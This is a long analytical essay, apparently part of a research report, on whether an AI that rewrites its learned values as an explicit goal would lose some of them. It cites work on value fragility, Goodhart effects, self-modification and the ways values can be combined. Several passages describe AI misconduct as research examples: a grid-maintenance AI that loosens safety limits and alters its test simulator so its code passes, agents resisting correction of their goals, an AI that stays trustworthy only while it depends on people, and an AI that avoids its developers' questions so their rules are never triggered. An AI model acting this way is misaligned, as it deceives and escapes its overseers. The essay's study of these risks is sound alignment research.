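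A difference in values that rarely affects what an ordinary AI does could affect almost everything a very capable one does. Writers on AI risk call this problem value fragility. Carlsmith uses the term for the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one optimizes very intensely will tend to be worth little by the other's standards. In a conversion, the two agents are the AI before and after its values are rewritten.

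The argument for value fragility relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. While the AI can complete only the tasks people bring it, *t* measures *r* perfectly. A more capable AI that wants to maximize *t* can look for tasks nobody requested, or invent trivial ones and complete millions of them a second. This is the easiest way to get a very high *t*, so the AI itself breaks the connection between *t* and *r*. It then routinely faces choices like the one between A and B, which never came up before.

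Something similar may happen to human moral views. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger going that far can take any of them. Beyond that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Under most moral systems, we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but the systems have very different implications for what someone with the power to rearrange the world should do.

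Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay about how good the future could be, gives another example. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied preferences, or things like knowledge and friendship. The disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, education and health help on all three views. A civilization that could design new kinds of minds might have to choose among them. It could fill the world with beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends and learn nothing, which would be wonderful on the first view and nearly worthless on the third.

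How much an AI loses by leaving out one value also depends on how its values combine. Suppose it cares about five things, each scored from 0 to 1, and its new goal leads to a future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. The future is worth 3.6 out of a possible 5 if the AI adds the scores, but nothing if it multiplies them. Forethought uses multiplication in a toy model where each factor's score is random and independent of the others. With five factors that each average 0.5, the average value of the future is only about 0.03. An AI that multiplies its values should worry much more about leaving one out than an AI that adds them. But its past choices may not show which it does if none of the scores was ever close to zero.

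### When a small error stays small

Not every inaccurate goal leads to disaster. Suppose the AI's old goal is a utility function *u* and its new goal, *v*, never differs from *u* by more than ε for any outcome. Let *x* be the outcome with the highest *v* and *y* the outcome with the highest *u*. Then

*u*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*x*) − ε ≥ *v*(*y*) − ε ≥ *u*(*y*) − 2ε

So however capable the AI is, it loses at most 2ε by pursuing *v*. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves a version of this for an agent that acts over many steps. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so that utility one step later counts γ times as much. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at every step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and the loss does not grow as time passes. The most it could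 gain is 1/(1 − γ), so with an error of 0.01 it loses at most 2% of the maximum.

The new goal has to be close to the old one in every case. "Maximize *t*" and "maximize *r*" give the same scores in every past case, but their scores for option A differ by 1,000. An AI that tested its new goal only on familiar cases could find no errors and still lose nearly everything it cared about.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that, for many environments and pairs of goals, pursuing an inaccurate goal at first helps with the true goal but harms it past some point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in some cases an agent pursuing an inaccurate goal ends up doing no better than if it hadn't optimized at all, while in others the true value rises without limit.

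Which of these happens can depend on whether extreme scores come mostly from real value or from error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimization stays useful when the true goal has the heavier tail, meaning that extremely high values of it are more common than extremely large errors. As the error's tail gets heavier, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. If the AI's original goal was to fulfill requests, "maximize *t*" would be a bad replacement in a world with ten requests and millions of possible unrequested tasks. The replacement would be less dangerous if almost every task worth the AI's time came from a request.

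Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a goal needs to contain for a very capable AI to pursue it safely. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what the AI could achieve by acting in complete ignorance. Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires a goal that contains at least

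*D* / *p*

bits of information about the true preferences. Here *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, they take the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing it about, averaged over the environments it might be in, and *p* is the highest of these figures. *D* is larger when pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave the AI further below the threshold. If no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the goal needs at least a million times *D* bits. The AI can't just memorize one good outcome, because that outcome will probably be out of reach and it will need many alternatives.

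Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and has the goal of reducing outages while passing safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An AI acting at random would be unlikely to cause a blackout, because it couldn't get its code accepted. They also prove that a limited AI can benefit from an imperfect goal, if something keeps it from departing too far from harmless behavior.

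The result seems to be less of a problem for an AI converting its own values than for a person writing a goal for a machine. Marklund and colleagues assume that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In an extension, they allow groups of outcomes with equal value, but the value of one group still gives no information about the others. Learned values probably generalize better than this. The AI could also put far more information into its goal than a person could, up to a copy of its entire network. But this would help only where the network contains an answer, and it contains none for the choice between A and B.

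### Doubts about value fragility

Carlsmith is not convinced that value is fragile in general. The argument for fragility needs a much better account of when and why two similar goals diverge. The AI researcher Katja Grace has also pointed out that the usual examples involve rather special differences. One is Yudkowsky's future without boredom, in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever. It doesn't follow that every small change to human values would be as bad.

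Carlsmith also takes the argument to its limit. If any small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, nobody could trust anyone else with great power, or even trust themselves a day later, because a person's values change slightly when they read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion and thinks many people would create a far better future than an AI that only wanted paperclips. An AI that believed values were this fragile would have strong reason to avoid conversion, but almost as much reason to avoid ordinary learning.

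Some goals are clearly not fragile. An AI that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a future optimized by an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. An AI that mainly wants to prevent suffering would be satisfied with most futures in which nothing can suffer. Two agents can also protect each other's values by caring a little about what the other wants. It is also unclear how hard an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty would have to optimize before it did something that an honest AI would find appalling.

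### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, thinks the fragility argument rests on a misunderstanding of what values are. He gives the example of someone who likes candy. This value consists of thousands of small influences that lead them, for example, to reach for candy when they see it or plan to get some when they are hungry. If they stopped salivating at the word "candy", they would still like candy, and nobody would expect the loss of that one influence to make them pursue a disastrous imitation of the original value.

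In Turner's view, such values guide a person's thinking, including what they consider next, rather than serving as a score that the rest of the mind tries to maximize. Turner compares two ways a mother might get her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A very clever child of the second kind would look for ways to fool her, so her judgment would have to be correct about every plan the child could think of. The first child has no reason to look for such plans and, if able to reflect, would avoid them, because being fooled would mean less real work.

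This is a good reason to think an AI's learned values could be imprecise without endangering its own aims. It is also a reason for the AI to be careful about conversion. If it writes its values as a utility function and then searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score, it puts itself in the position of the second child. Its search can exploit mistakes that did no harm while its values were guiding its thinking. The conversion itself would then create the fragility that makes an inaccurate conversion so harmful.

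Turner's reply has limits, though. Turner accepts that anyone who chooses the best-looking of several plans will sometimes pick one that looks better than it is. This matters more as an AI compares more plans, whether or not its goal is explicit. An AI can also face an extreme option without searching for one, if someone offers it a choice that includes one. And an AI could write down a goal without maximizing it, for example by using it only to compare plans it already considers reasonable. That would reduce the danger but also make the explicit goal less important.

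### When self-modification is safe by the AI's present standards

A goal-preserving AI would avoid any change that it expected to set back its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what an agent needs in order to do this reliably. It compares three kinds of agent, each able to rewrite itself in any way.

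- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It does best by giving itself a utility function that scores everything as perfect. For example, a chess-playing agent that found a bug letting it edit its goals could replace "win" with a constant score of 1 and stop caring about chess.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but doesn't take into account that modifying itself will change how it acts. It sees no difference between a harmless modification and a ruinous one, and may choose either.
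- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how each modification will change its behavior. It makes only modifications that are harmless by its current standards.

To state the last result exactly, let π₁ be the agent's original policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π*ₜ* be the policy it has at time *t* after any modifications. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and let *Q*₁(*h*, *a*) be the expected utility of taking action *a* next, measured by the original utility function. If π₁ was optimal, then

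*Q*₁(*h*, π*ₜ*(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*))

The modified agent always does as well, by the original standard, as the unmodified one would have done. If a new policy would lead to worse actions after an observation the agent thinks is possible, adopting it would lower the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent would not adopt it.

This supports the idea that a rational AI would refuse a conversion that lost some of its values if it could keep them intact instead. An AI that chose a new goal by asking how satisfied it would be afterwards would make the hedonistic agent's mistake, and would probably pick whichever goal was easiest to satisfy.

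However, the theorem assumes an agent that already has a utility function, which an AI considering conversion lacks. Such an AI can't compute the expected utility of adopting "maximize *t*" if its present values don't rank A against B. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows when its actions will modify it. It guarantees good behavior only in situations the agent reaches, so the new policy might be bad in others.

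Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist people who tried to correct its goals, even if its designers had made a mistake. An agent designed to learn its utility function gradually might try to stop the learning. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct goals that give an agent no reason to resist updates made through designated channels. An AI unsure about its conversion could build such a channel into the new goal, so that it could correct mistakes later. It would still have to decide what could make changes through the channel and by what standard.

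### What happens when the AI makes small mistakes

An AI that isn't perfectly rational has weaker guarantees. Tětek and colleagues studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best available by a small amount, ε, measured in total discounted utility. If such an agent can modify itself, its loss at step *t*, measured from that point onwards, can be as high as

ε / γ^(*t* − 1)

up to the most it could possibly lose, 1/(1 − γ). The bound grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A large loss in the distant future looks small today, so an agent that tolerates small mistakes today may accept a modification that will later be ruinous. For example, if γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the agent could have lost everything after about 690 steps.

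This is the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Still, the loss can keep growing for a careless reasoner with the right utility function, while it never grows for an accurate reasoner with a slightly wrong one. An AI might conclude that it should convert once, very carefully, and then stop modifying itself. But knowing that it makes mistakes may not help much, because it would be just as likely to make mistakes when deciding how to allow for them.

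### Weighing the loss against drift

Everitt and colleagues' agent keeps its values unless it chooses to change them. An AI whose values are drifting loses some of them whether or not it rewrites them as an explicit goal, so it has to compare the loss from rewriting with the loss from drift.

Suppose drift destroys 1% of what the AI values in each generation, where a generation might be a new version of the AI. After *n* generations, it has 0.99*ⁿ* of its original values left. That is 82% after 20 generations and 37% after 100. If a conversion would keep 60% and the explicit goal would never drift, then conversion leaves the AI better off once 0.99*ⁿ* is less than 0.6. This happens when

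*n* > ln 0.6 / ln 0.99 ≈ 50.8

So the conversion pays only beyond about 51 generations. The table gives the first generation at which conversion comes out ahead for other figures.

| Loss to drift per generation | Conversion keeps 90% | Conversion keeps 60% | Conversion keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 1% | 11 | 51 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 511 | 1,204 |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either kind of loss for an advanced AI. The comparison also considers only what is left at the end. An AI that cared equally about every generation would have to count the early ones, when drift has done little damage and conversion has already removed 40%. With 1% drift per generation and a conversion that keeps 60%, converting at the start would be better overall only if the AI expected at least about 111 generations.

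The model assumes that drift continues at a constant rate, though it slowed in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. It also assumes that the AI never recovers what it loses and that an explicit goal doesn't drift. If the explicit goal lost 0.2% per generation, the AI would have to wait 64 generations instead of 51.

The AI could also keep a copy of its whole mind to restore later, or wait to convert until it had a better method. If its values drifted by 1% per generation, it would still have about 90% of them after ten generations. If it could then convert and keep 80% of those, it would end up with about 72% of its original values, compared with 60% if it had converted immediately. An AI that expects to get better at understanding itself therefore has a good reason to wait, unless its values are drifting quickly.

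The most serious difficulty is estimating the 60%. The AI has to judge how much of what it values would survive, using the same values it is thinking of replacing. If those values have gaps, there may be no correct figure. For example, adopting "maximize *t*" preserves everything the AI values in the past cases. In the choice between A and B, it preserves everything if tasks were what mattered, but nothing if requests were what mattered.

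The AI might treat the two possibilities as equally likely and measure each result as a share of the best one available. It would then expect an average share of 50% from adopting "maximize *t*" and 50.5% from adopting "maximize *r*", because B achieves 1% of the possible tasks. If it counted tasks and requests directly instead, "maximize *t*" would score 500 and "maximize *r*" would score 10. Its learned values do not determine which calculation to use.

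The AI's estimate of how much the conversion would preserve could also be biased. An assistant that had learned to give people reassuring estimates might give itself one too. If it expected to keep 60% but kept only 40%, the break-even point would move from 51 generations to 92. After converting, the AI would judge the result by its new goal and might see nothing wrong.

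## Which values survive the conversion

A conversion that preserves 60% of what an AI values might preserve some values more than others. For example, it might leave the AI's honesty intact and remove its curiosity altogether. A value can also survive in a weaker form. The AI may keep it only as a means to something else, or give it so little weight in the explicit goal that it never changes a decision.

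### Five features that might protect a value

A value seems more likely to survive if the AI can easily state it in concepts it already uses. Ngo argues in *Value systematization* that we should judge a value's simplicity relative to the agent's existing picture of the world. An AI with a concept of a person can state "help people" in two words, even though a description of a person in terms of atoms would be enormous. But an AI may also drop a value that is easy to state. During training, "get a high reward" is about as simple as a goal can be. Once training stops, there are no more rewards, and it is no longer clear what the goal requires. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested that an AI could care about reward on the condition that its developers will use the current task for training. Ngo replies that this condition has many awkward cases, such as when the AI's own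 actions affect whether the developers use the task, or when they are training several versions of the AI on different tasks. He expects an AI that keeps systematizing its values to move from valuing reward towards valuing outcomes in the world, which make sense as goals whether or not it is in training.

Values that apply widely may be more likely to survive the conversion. An AI in an unfamiliar situation will get more guidance from "reduce suffering" than from "don't interrupt users while they are typing". But a value that applies everywhere can also conflict with the others more often. Someone who has systematized most of their morals may still keep an odd private promise to a friend, because it rarely conflicts with their other values.

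Strong or frequently active values have the most influence on what the AI does, but they may not be the ones that survive. Nate Soares gives a human example in *Niceness is unnatural*. Someone greatly enjoys making snide remarks about people outside their own group but has a faint doubt about it. After thinking it over, they act on the doubt and stop.

The most influential values may be the ones active while the AI is reflecting. In an interview on AXRP, the shard theorist Quintin Pope discusses people who keep cookies out of sight because they know they would eat them. The craving is powerful when the cookies are in front of them, but they decide to hide the cookies at a time when other considerations have more influence. An AI that rewrote its values while thinking abstractly might likewise give little weight to a tendency that controlled most of its conversations.

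A value may also survive because the AI's other values endorse it. Pope points out that most people want to go on being good people but would happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another. Their other values support the first trait and are indifferent to the second. But this support can be conditional. If an AI's other values favor kindness only because it earns people's trust, they will equally favor another way of earning it. A goal can also survive without support from other values. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. When it examines this goal, it sees that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, so it has a reason to keep the goal.

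Finally, an AI has more reason to keep a value it holds as an end, because it will give up a means as soon as it finds a better one. But an end can become a means, as honesty did for the utilitarian in Ngo's example. A means can also become an end. Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who drive to the same grocery store so often that they miss the route when they move away. An AI could also lose an end by writing it down in the wrong form. A commenter on *Value systematization* notes that someone with a strict rule against lying would not tell one lie for a 10% chance of preventing 20 others. If an AI that cared about honesty for its own sake wrote the goal as "as few lies as possible", it would tell the lie, because it would expect to prevent two.

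### Why an AI might discard curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity to argue that an AI may have no use for many of the drives we value in ourselves. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, they accept that any capable agent must investigate things it doesn't understand. People do this partly because they enjoy finding things out, but an AI could instead calculate what the information is worth. If *i* is what it might learn and *a* is an action it could take, the value of the information is

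E[max EU(*a* | *i*)] − max EU(*a*)

This is the expected utility of the best action after learning *i*, averaged over everything the AI might learn, minus the expected utility of the best action now. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a discolored patch of ground hides something worth 1,000 units, and digging reduces utility by 50. Digging without scanning first would lose 40 units on average, so the AI would leave the patch alone. If a scan could reveal what was there, the AI would dig 1% of the time and gain 950 units each time it dug. The scan is therefore worth up to 9.5 units, and the AI can calculate this without feeling curious.

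Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that curiosity leads people to discoveries no calculation would have suggested. They reply that people already have a sense of which oddities deserve attention. We are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, a little curious about a discolored patch of ground, and not at all curious about why our hands are still attached in the morning. An AI could learn from past cases which kinds of information turn out to be useful for unforeseen reasons. It might do better than we do, since people have often found stories about Thor more interesting than the mathematics of lightning.

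Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about novelty. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then make the best one forever. It would have explored as much as its goal required, and the repetition would not bore it. They think the argument also applies to honor, friendship and a sense of duty to one's parents.

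This explains why an AI without curiosity would not add it. To explain why a curious AI might remove it, they distinguish the impulse to investigate from people's attitudes towards it. People enjoy their curiosity, value knowledge for its own sake, and may even feel some kinship with a raccoon investigating a sealed container. An AI might have the impulse without any of these attitudes. It could then conclude that its curiosity was a crude substitute for calculation, which it had outgrown.

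The argument is convincing for an impulse the AI doesn't endorse. But an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would lose something by switching to the calculation, which gives no weight to knowledge that serves no other goal, so it would have the usual reason to refuse. It might also keep a quick instinct to avoid having to calculate, although the instinct would then only be a means. Yudkowsky and Soares describe replacement as the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a certain one. They accept that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

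*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) analyzed the prompts from 54 runs in which language models modified themselves. Every model embraced curiosity in at least five of its nine runs, and the same was true of clarity and honesty. This is slight evidence against the idea that models readily discard curiosity. But the analysis covers values the models expressed in prompts, where a model gives up very little by keeping curiosity, and an AI redesigning its own mind would face a different choice.

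### Whether kindness is as exposed

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to remove kindness for the same reason. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares explains that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making it easier to form alliances and gain trust. An agent could also do this by building a reputation for honesty, making its thinking easy for others to read, or merging with potential allies. Soares imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends unkind strategies when it thinks about game theory. If it noticed the conflict, it might choose the game-theoretic strategies and replace its kindness with a more efficient way of securing cooperation.

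An AI could also lose its kindness because that kindness is narrow. In another of Soares's examples, an AI is kind only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera. It notices that it doesn't care about people it can't see. It could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone, but it could also stop caring about the person in front of it. Soares admits that each of these stories is implausible on its own. They illustrate how a small difference in the way an AI resolves such conflicts can make a large difference to what it does afterwards.

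The comparison with curiosity works only if the AI values kindness as a means to something else. Almost any agent can replace curiosity with a calculation and still get the information it needs. But if an AI wants people's lives to go well, a reputation for honesty is no substitute. Reflection has also sometimes led humans to care about more people. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who had been indifferent to slavery because it happened to others, and who came to think that it mattered.

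Pope is more optimistic about passing human values on to an AI. Blind and sighted people receive very different information but have similar moral values, and people who have lived with half a brain since shortly after birth behave much like everyone else. Pope takes this as evidence that varied learning processes can produce human values. Soares could reply that all these people still have human brains. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he suggests that people may use the same mental machinery to model others and themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI whose models of people were nothing like its model of itself might learn to predict suffering without being troubled by it. Pope's examples don't rule this out, but they suggest that human values depend less on particular experiences than one might expect.

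### What the learned values might become

Instead of keeping or discarding its values one by one, an AI might merge several of them. Ngo lists six possible results.

| Learned values | What they might become |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with humans, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over humans |
| Curiosity, access to tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
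| Human morality and coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in some idealized setting |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Gaining high reward | Making as many of a certain kind of "molecular squiggle" as possible |

Ngo considers two of the possible outcomes helpful, benevolence and doing what the human would have wanted. Obedience contributes to one of these if the AI combines it with human morality, but to reward-seeking if the AI combines it with appearing trustworthy. So even if we knew an AI's learned values, we couldn't predict what would become of each without knowing which ones the AI would group together.

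Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could be intelligent enough to understand that its developers wanted helpful outcomes and still not choose them. They compare it to people, whom evolution shaped to pass on their genes. People now understand this, but they don't try to correct themselves by spending all their time at sperm and egg donor clinics. They use the values they already have to decide what to change about themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would do the same. The analogy does not show that the result would be harmful, because an AI that already cared about its developers' intentions could choose to care about them more consistently.

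A commenter on *Value systematization* questioned whether an AI would come to want power for its own sake. Political movements and charities seek influence, but they want it to help people or change society. Ngo replied that an AI's final goals will probably resemble what training rewarded, which likely includes gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources. Both may be right about different AIs. Either way, influence has an advantage over the other values, because an AI that stopped wanting it as an end would usually still want it as a means.

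The last row of the table refers to Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular shapes that seem pointless to us. Ngo doubts this for two reasons. First, an AI that started with values related to its training tasks would see this outcome as alien and undesirable, and would hesitate to change so radically. Second, the simplest values need not be about molecules. Even a superintelligence would think in concepts at many scales, so "maximize power" or "maximize intelligence" could be about as simple for it as a goal about molecular shapes, and much closer to what it originally valued. Ngo thinks "maximize human flourishing" might be nearly as simple.

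The appeal to large scales is persuasive, but an AI's reluctance to change might not prevent a long series of small changes that each looked acceptable at the time. An AI could also end up with alien values without simplifying them at all, so doubts about squiggles are not a reason to expect a familiar outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares call their cheesecake example a simplification, and expect an AI's actual preferences to be extremely complicated and only loosely related to its training.

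### How the combining rule decides which value loses

Suppose an AI decides to keep all its values and combine them into one goal. It values completing tasks, learning and honesty, and has to choose between two policies. Policy X allows lying whenever it is useful and scores 10 on tasks, 9 on learning and 0 on honesty. Policy Y scores 6 on each.

The AI could add the scores, go with the majority of its values, or multiply the scores. Economists call the result of multiplying them the Nash product, because the method comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining.

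| Rule | Policy X | Policy Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 19 | 18 | X |
| Count the values that favor each policy | 2 | 1 | X |
| Multiply the scores | 0 | 216 | Y |
| Double the honesty scores, then add | 19 | 24 | Y |
| Double the honesty scores, then multiply | 0 | 432 | Y |

If the AI adds the scores or goes with the majority, honesty remains part of its goal but doesn't affect which policy it chooses. Doubling the honesty scores, or multiplying them by any factor above 7/6 (about 1.17), reverses the result of addition, even though this may only amount to measuring honesty in smaller units. The AI cannot determine from the nature of honesty or learning how many units of one are worth a unit of the other.

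The AI could try to standardize the units by giving each value's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. If X and Y are the only options, X then scores 2 in total and Y scores 1. If the AI also has policy Z, which originally scores 0 for tasks, 0 for learning and 6 for honesty, Z becomes the worst option for tasks and learning. Y's standardized scores become 0.6, 0.67 and 1, for a total of 2.27, while X still scores 2. Adding Z therefore makes the AI switch from X to Y, even though Z is no better than Y in any respect and the AI would never choose it.

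Multiplication avoids the problem of units, because doubling the honesty scores doubles the product for both policies. But the result does depend on where zero is. In Nash's theory, zero is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. For an AI, failing to agree might mean keeping its learned values as they are. Suppose honesty would then score −5, because the AI already lies often, while tasks and learning would still score 0. Measured from those scores, X gives honesty a gain of 5 and Y gives it a gain of 11. The products are 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 for X and 6 × 6 × 11 = 396 for Y, so the AI chooses X. A value with little influence on the AI's present behavior can therefore do badly even under a rule that seems to protect it.

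### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to favor addition. The theorem is about combining the preferences of a group of people, but we can apply it to the values of one AI. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each value ranks lotteries in a way that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
2. The combined goal also meets those conditions.
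3. If every value is indifferent between two lotteries, the combined goal is indifferent too.

Harsanyi showed that the combined utility function *U* must then be a weighted sum of the separate utility functions, apart from a constant *c*:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*

If the combined goal also favors any lottery that at least one value favors and none opposes, the AI can give every value a positive weight.

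An AI that combines its values by multiplying their scores can choose an option that is worse by every one of those values. Suppose it has two values, and it can either score 4 on each or toss a fair coin to decide which scores 10 and which scores 0. The coin toss is better for both values, because each would score 5 on average. But if the AI multiplies the scores in each outcome, the certain option is worth 16 and the coin toss is worth 0 whichever way it lands, so the AI chooses the certain option. It could multiply the average scores instead, which would make the coin toss worth 25. But then it would value the toss more highly than either possible result, and after the coin landed it would want to toss it again.

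An AI that accepts Harsanyi's assumptions therefore has a good reason to add its values, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the choice between X and Y, the AI chooses Y if it gives honesty more than 7/6 of the weight it gives tasks and learning, and X if it gives honesty less than that. Even equal weights have no meaning until the AI chooses a unit for each value. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any value a minimum score, since honesty can have a positive weight and still score 0.

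The AI might also reject Harsanyi's assumptions. Its learned values may not rank every pair of lotteries, and it can avoid the usual kinds of exploitation without complete preferences. If it cared about giving each value a fair chance, it might prefer the coin toss to either result.

### Whether the values would reach a compromise

Shard theorists tend to expect that most of an AI's values will keep some influence through a process similar to bargaining. Suppose an AI likes games and wants to finish its work, but interrupts the work whenever it comes across a game. It could often get more of both by finishing the work first and playing afterwards. This change serves both values, so the AI can become more consistent without giving up either.

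Pope once expected a mind's shards to make every beneficial trade of this kind, and to arrange something like insurance so that each would keep some influence where it might otherwise lose out. On AXRP, he explained that he now thinks this would take far too much computation. To give each value the right weight, the AI would have to predict which situations it will face and which values each will activate. If it expected to spend the next decade in laboratories, it might give little weight to values that affect it only in conversation. If it then spent the decade talking to people, those values would have too little influence. Pope expects something more like a set of negotiated coalitions than a single final objective.

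In Soares's account, the outcome depends on how the AI resolves inconsistencies, and a faint doubt may override even the strongest value. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory but thinks it misses how far systematization could change an agent's motives. Bargaining among values could produce a coalition that leaves some of them with almost no power. Ngo is therefore skeptical when people cite shards as a reason to think AI is very unlikely to be dangerous.

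The dispute partly depends on how an AI would combine its values when it reflects. If each value had a veto over changes that would leave it less satisfied, every value would keep some influence. But if the AI chose the option with the most total support, two of its values could override the third, as they do when policy X wins. A neural network doesn't obviously give each value a veto, and a tendency that is inactive while the AI is reflecting can't block a change. Compromise seems most likely among values that the AI is aware of when it decides and can satisfy together, and much less likely for a value that directly opposes several others.

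The wish to remain good might help protect an AI's other values. Pope argues that this abstract wish is much easier to learn than all the details of good behavior, and that people often find it easier to want to be good in future than to be good now. In his informal tests, an early OpenAI model agreed to press a button that would make it hate humans, because once it hated them it would be glad it had pressed the button. GPT-4 identified this argument as bad. But an AI that could identify such bad arguments might still choose a conversion that it mistakenly believed would preserve its values.

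### When and in what order the AI reflects

An AI could reach different results from the same values if it considered its options in a different order. Suppose it chooses among goals A, B and C by comparing two at a time, each time picking the one that most of its values favor.

| Value | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A | B | C |
| Learning | B | C | A |
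| Honesty | C | A | B |

Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it compares two of these goals and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. For example, if it starts with A and B, it picks A, then replaces A with C. The order of comparison therefore determines the final goal, and the AI may have no reason to choose one order over another. It could avoid this by adding up scores, but it would then have to choose units and weights.

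The results of human reflection can also depend on chance. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six. These people doubt that the same thought would have come to them later, or would have mattered as much if it had. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members each adjust their views until they reach a stable position. Every member was certain to reach one, but the community rarely settled on a small number of positions. Copies of an AI would start out much more alike than the members of most communities. But if they reflected separately, with different memories, they might each reach a stable goal and still disagree.

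Which values survive also depends on the AI's circumstances when it examines them. Ngo compares an AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. While an AI depends on people, appearing trustworthy helps it get nearly everything else it wants. If it first examines its values after it has become powerful, it may no longer see the point of appearing trustworthy. An AI could therefore behave well for years without having decided what it would do with real power.

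### Weighted and if-else compromises

An explicit goal could be either a weighted or an if-else compromise, and turning one into the other changes how each value affects the AI's choices. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, an AI does whatever will earn it reward, except in the 5% of circumstances where its developers' written rules clearly forbid something. There it obeys the rules, even when that earns it less reward. Suppose the AI rewrote this as a weighted goal, with 5% of the weight on the rules and 95% on reward. If obeying was worth 10 by the standard of the rules and disobeying was worth 10 in reward, obeying would score 0.5 and disobeying would score 9.5. The AI would now disobey in this case, whereas before it obeyed in every case where the rules clearly forbade something. The rules would also slightly influence its choices in all the other cases, where they previously had no influence.

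A weighted goal has advantages. An AI that pursues its values separately can miss opportunities to serve several at once. Kokotajlo describes someone who adopts their colleagues' aims at work and an activist group's aims when volunteering in their free time. This person might never notice that their employer could help the activists' cause at very little cost.

If the AI keeps the if-else form in its explicit goal, whether a value survives depends on the condition attached to it. The AI might avoid the circumstances that activate the value, as people hide cookies to avoid temptation. For example, it could stop asking its developers questions whose answers might clearly forbid something it wanted to do. It might also drop a condition that had never applied. Kokotajlo suggests that an organization's goals probably contain many such exceptions.

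### Prospects for five kinds of value

The features that protect a value often work against each other, so the judgments below are tentative. They apply to an AI that already has each value and is deciding what to put in its explicit goal.

| Kind of value | What favors it | What threatens it | How well supported the judgment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against certain acts | They are short and familiar, and they help others trust the AI. | The AI may restate them as outcomes, treat them as a means, or find that they conflict. | Moderately. Utilitarians provide a human example, but nobody knows how often an AI would follow it. |
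| Loyalty to particular people | The AI may care about them as an end, and no general value can fully replace them. | It applies narrowly, and the AI may absorb it into concern for people in general. | Weakly. The evidence comes mostly from human attachments and invented examples. |
| Curiosity | Information helps with most goals, and the AI may also enjoy or endorse seeking it. | The AI can calculate what information is worth and may see the impulse as inefficient. | Fairly well for an impulse the AI doesn't endorse, but weakly for curiosity it values as an end. |
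| Wish for influence | It is broad, easy to state and useful for almost any other goal. | It conflicts with obedience, and the AI may see that it wants influence only for the sake of something else. | Well for influence as a means. The case for influence as an end is speculative. |
| Concern for welfare | It is broad and can absorb many other moral values. | It may apply only to people the AI can see, or the AI may find another way to gain their trust. | Weakly in both directions. People have both widened and abandoned their concern for others after reflection. |

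## What experiments on current models show

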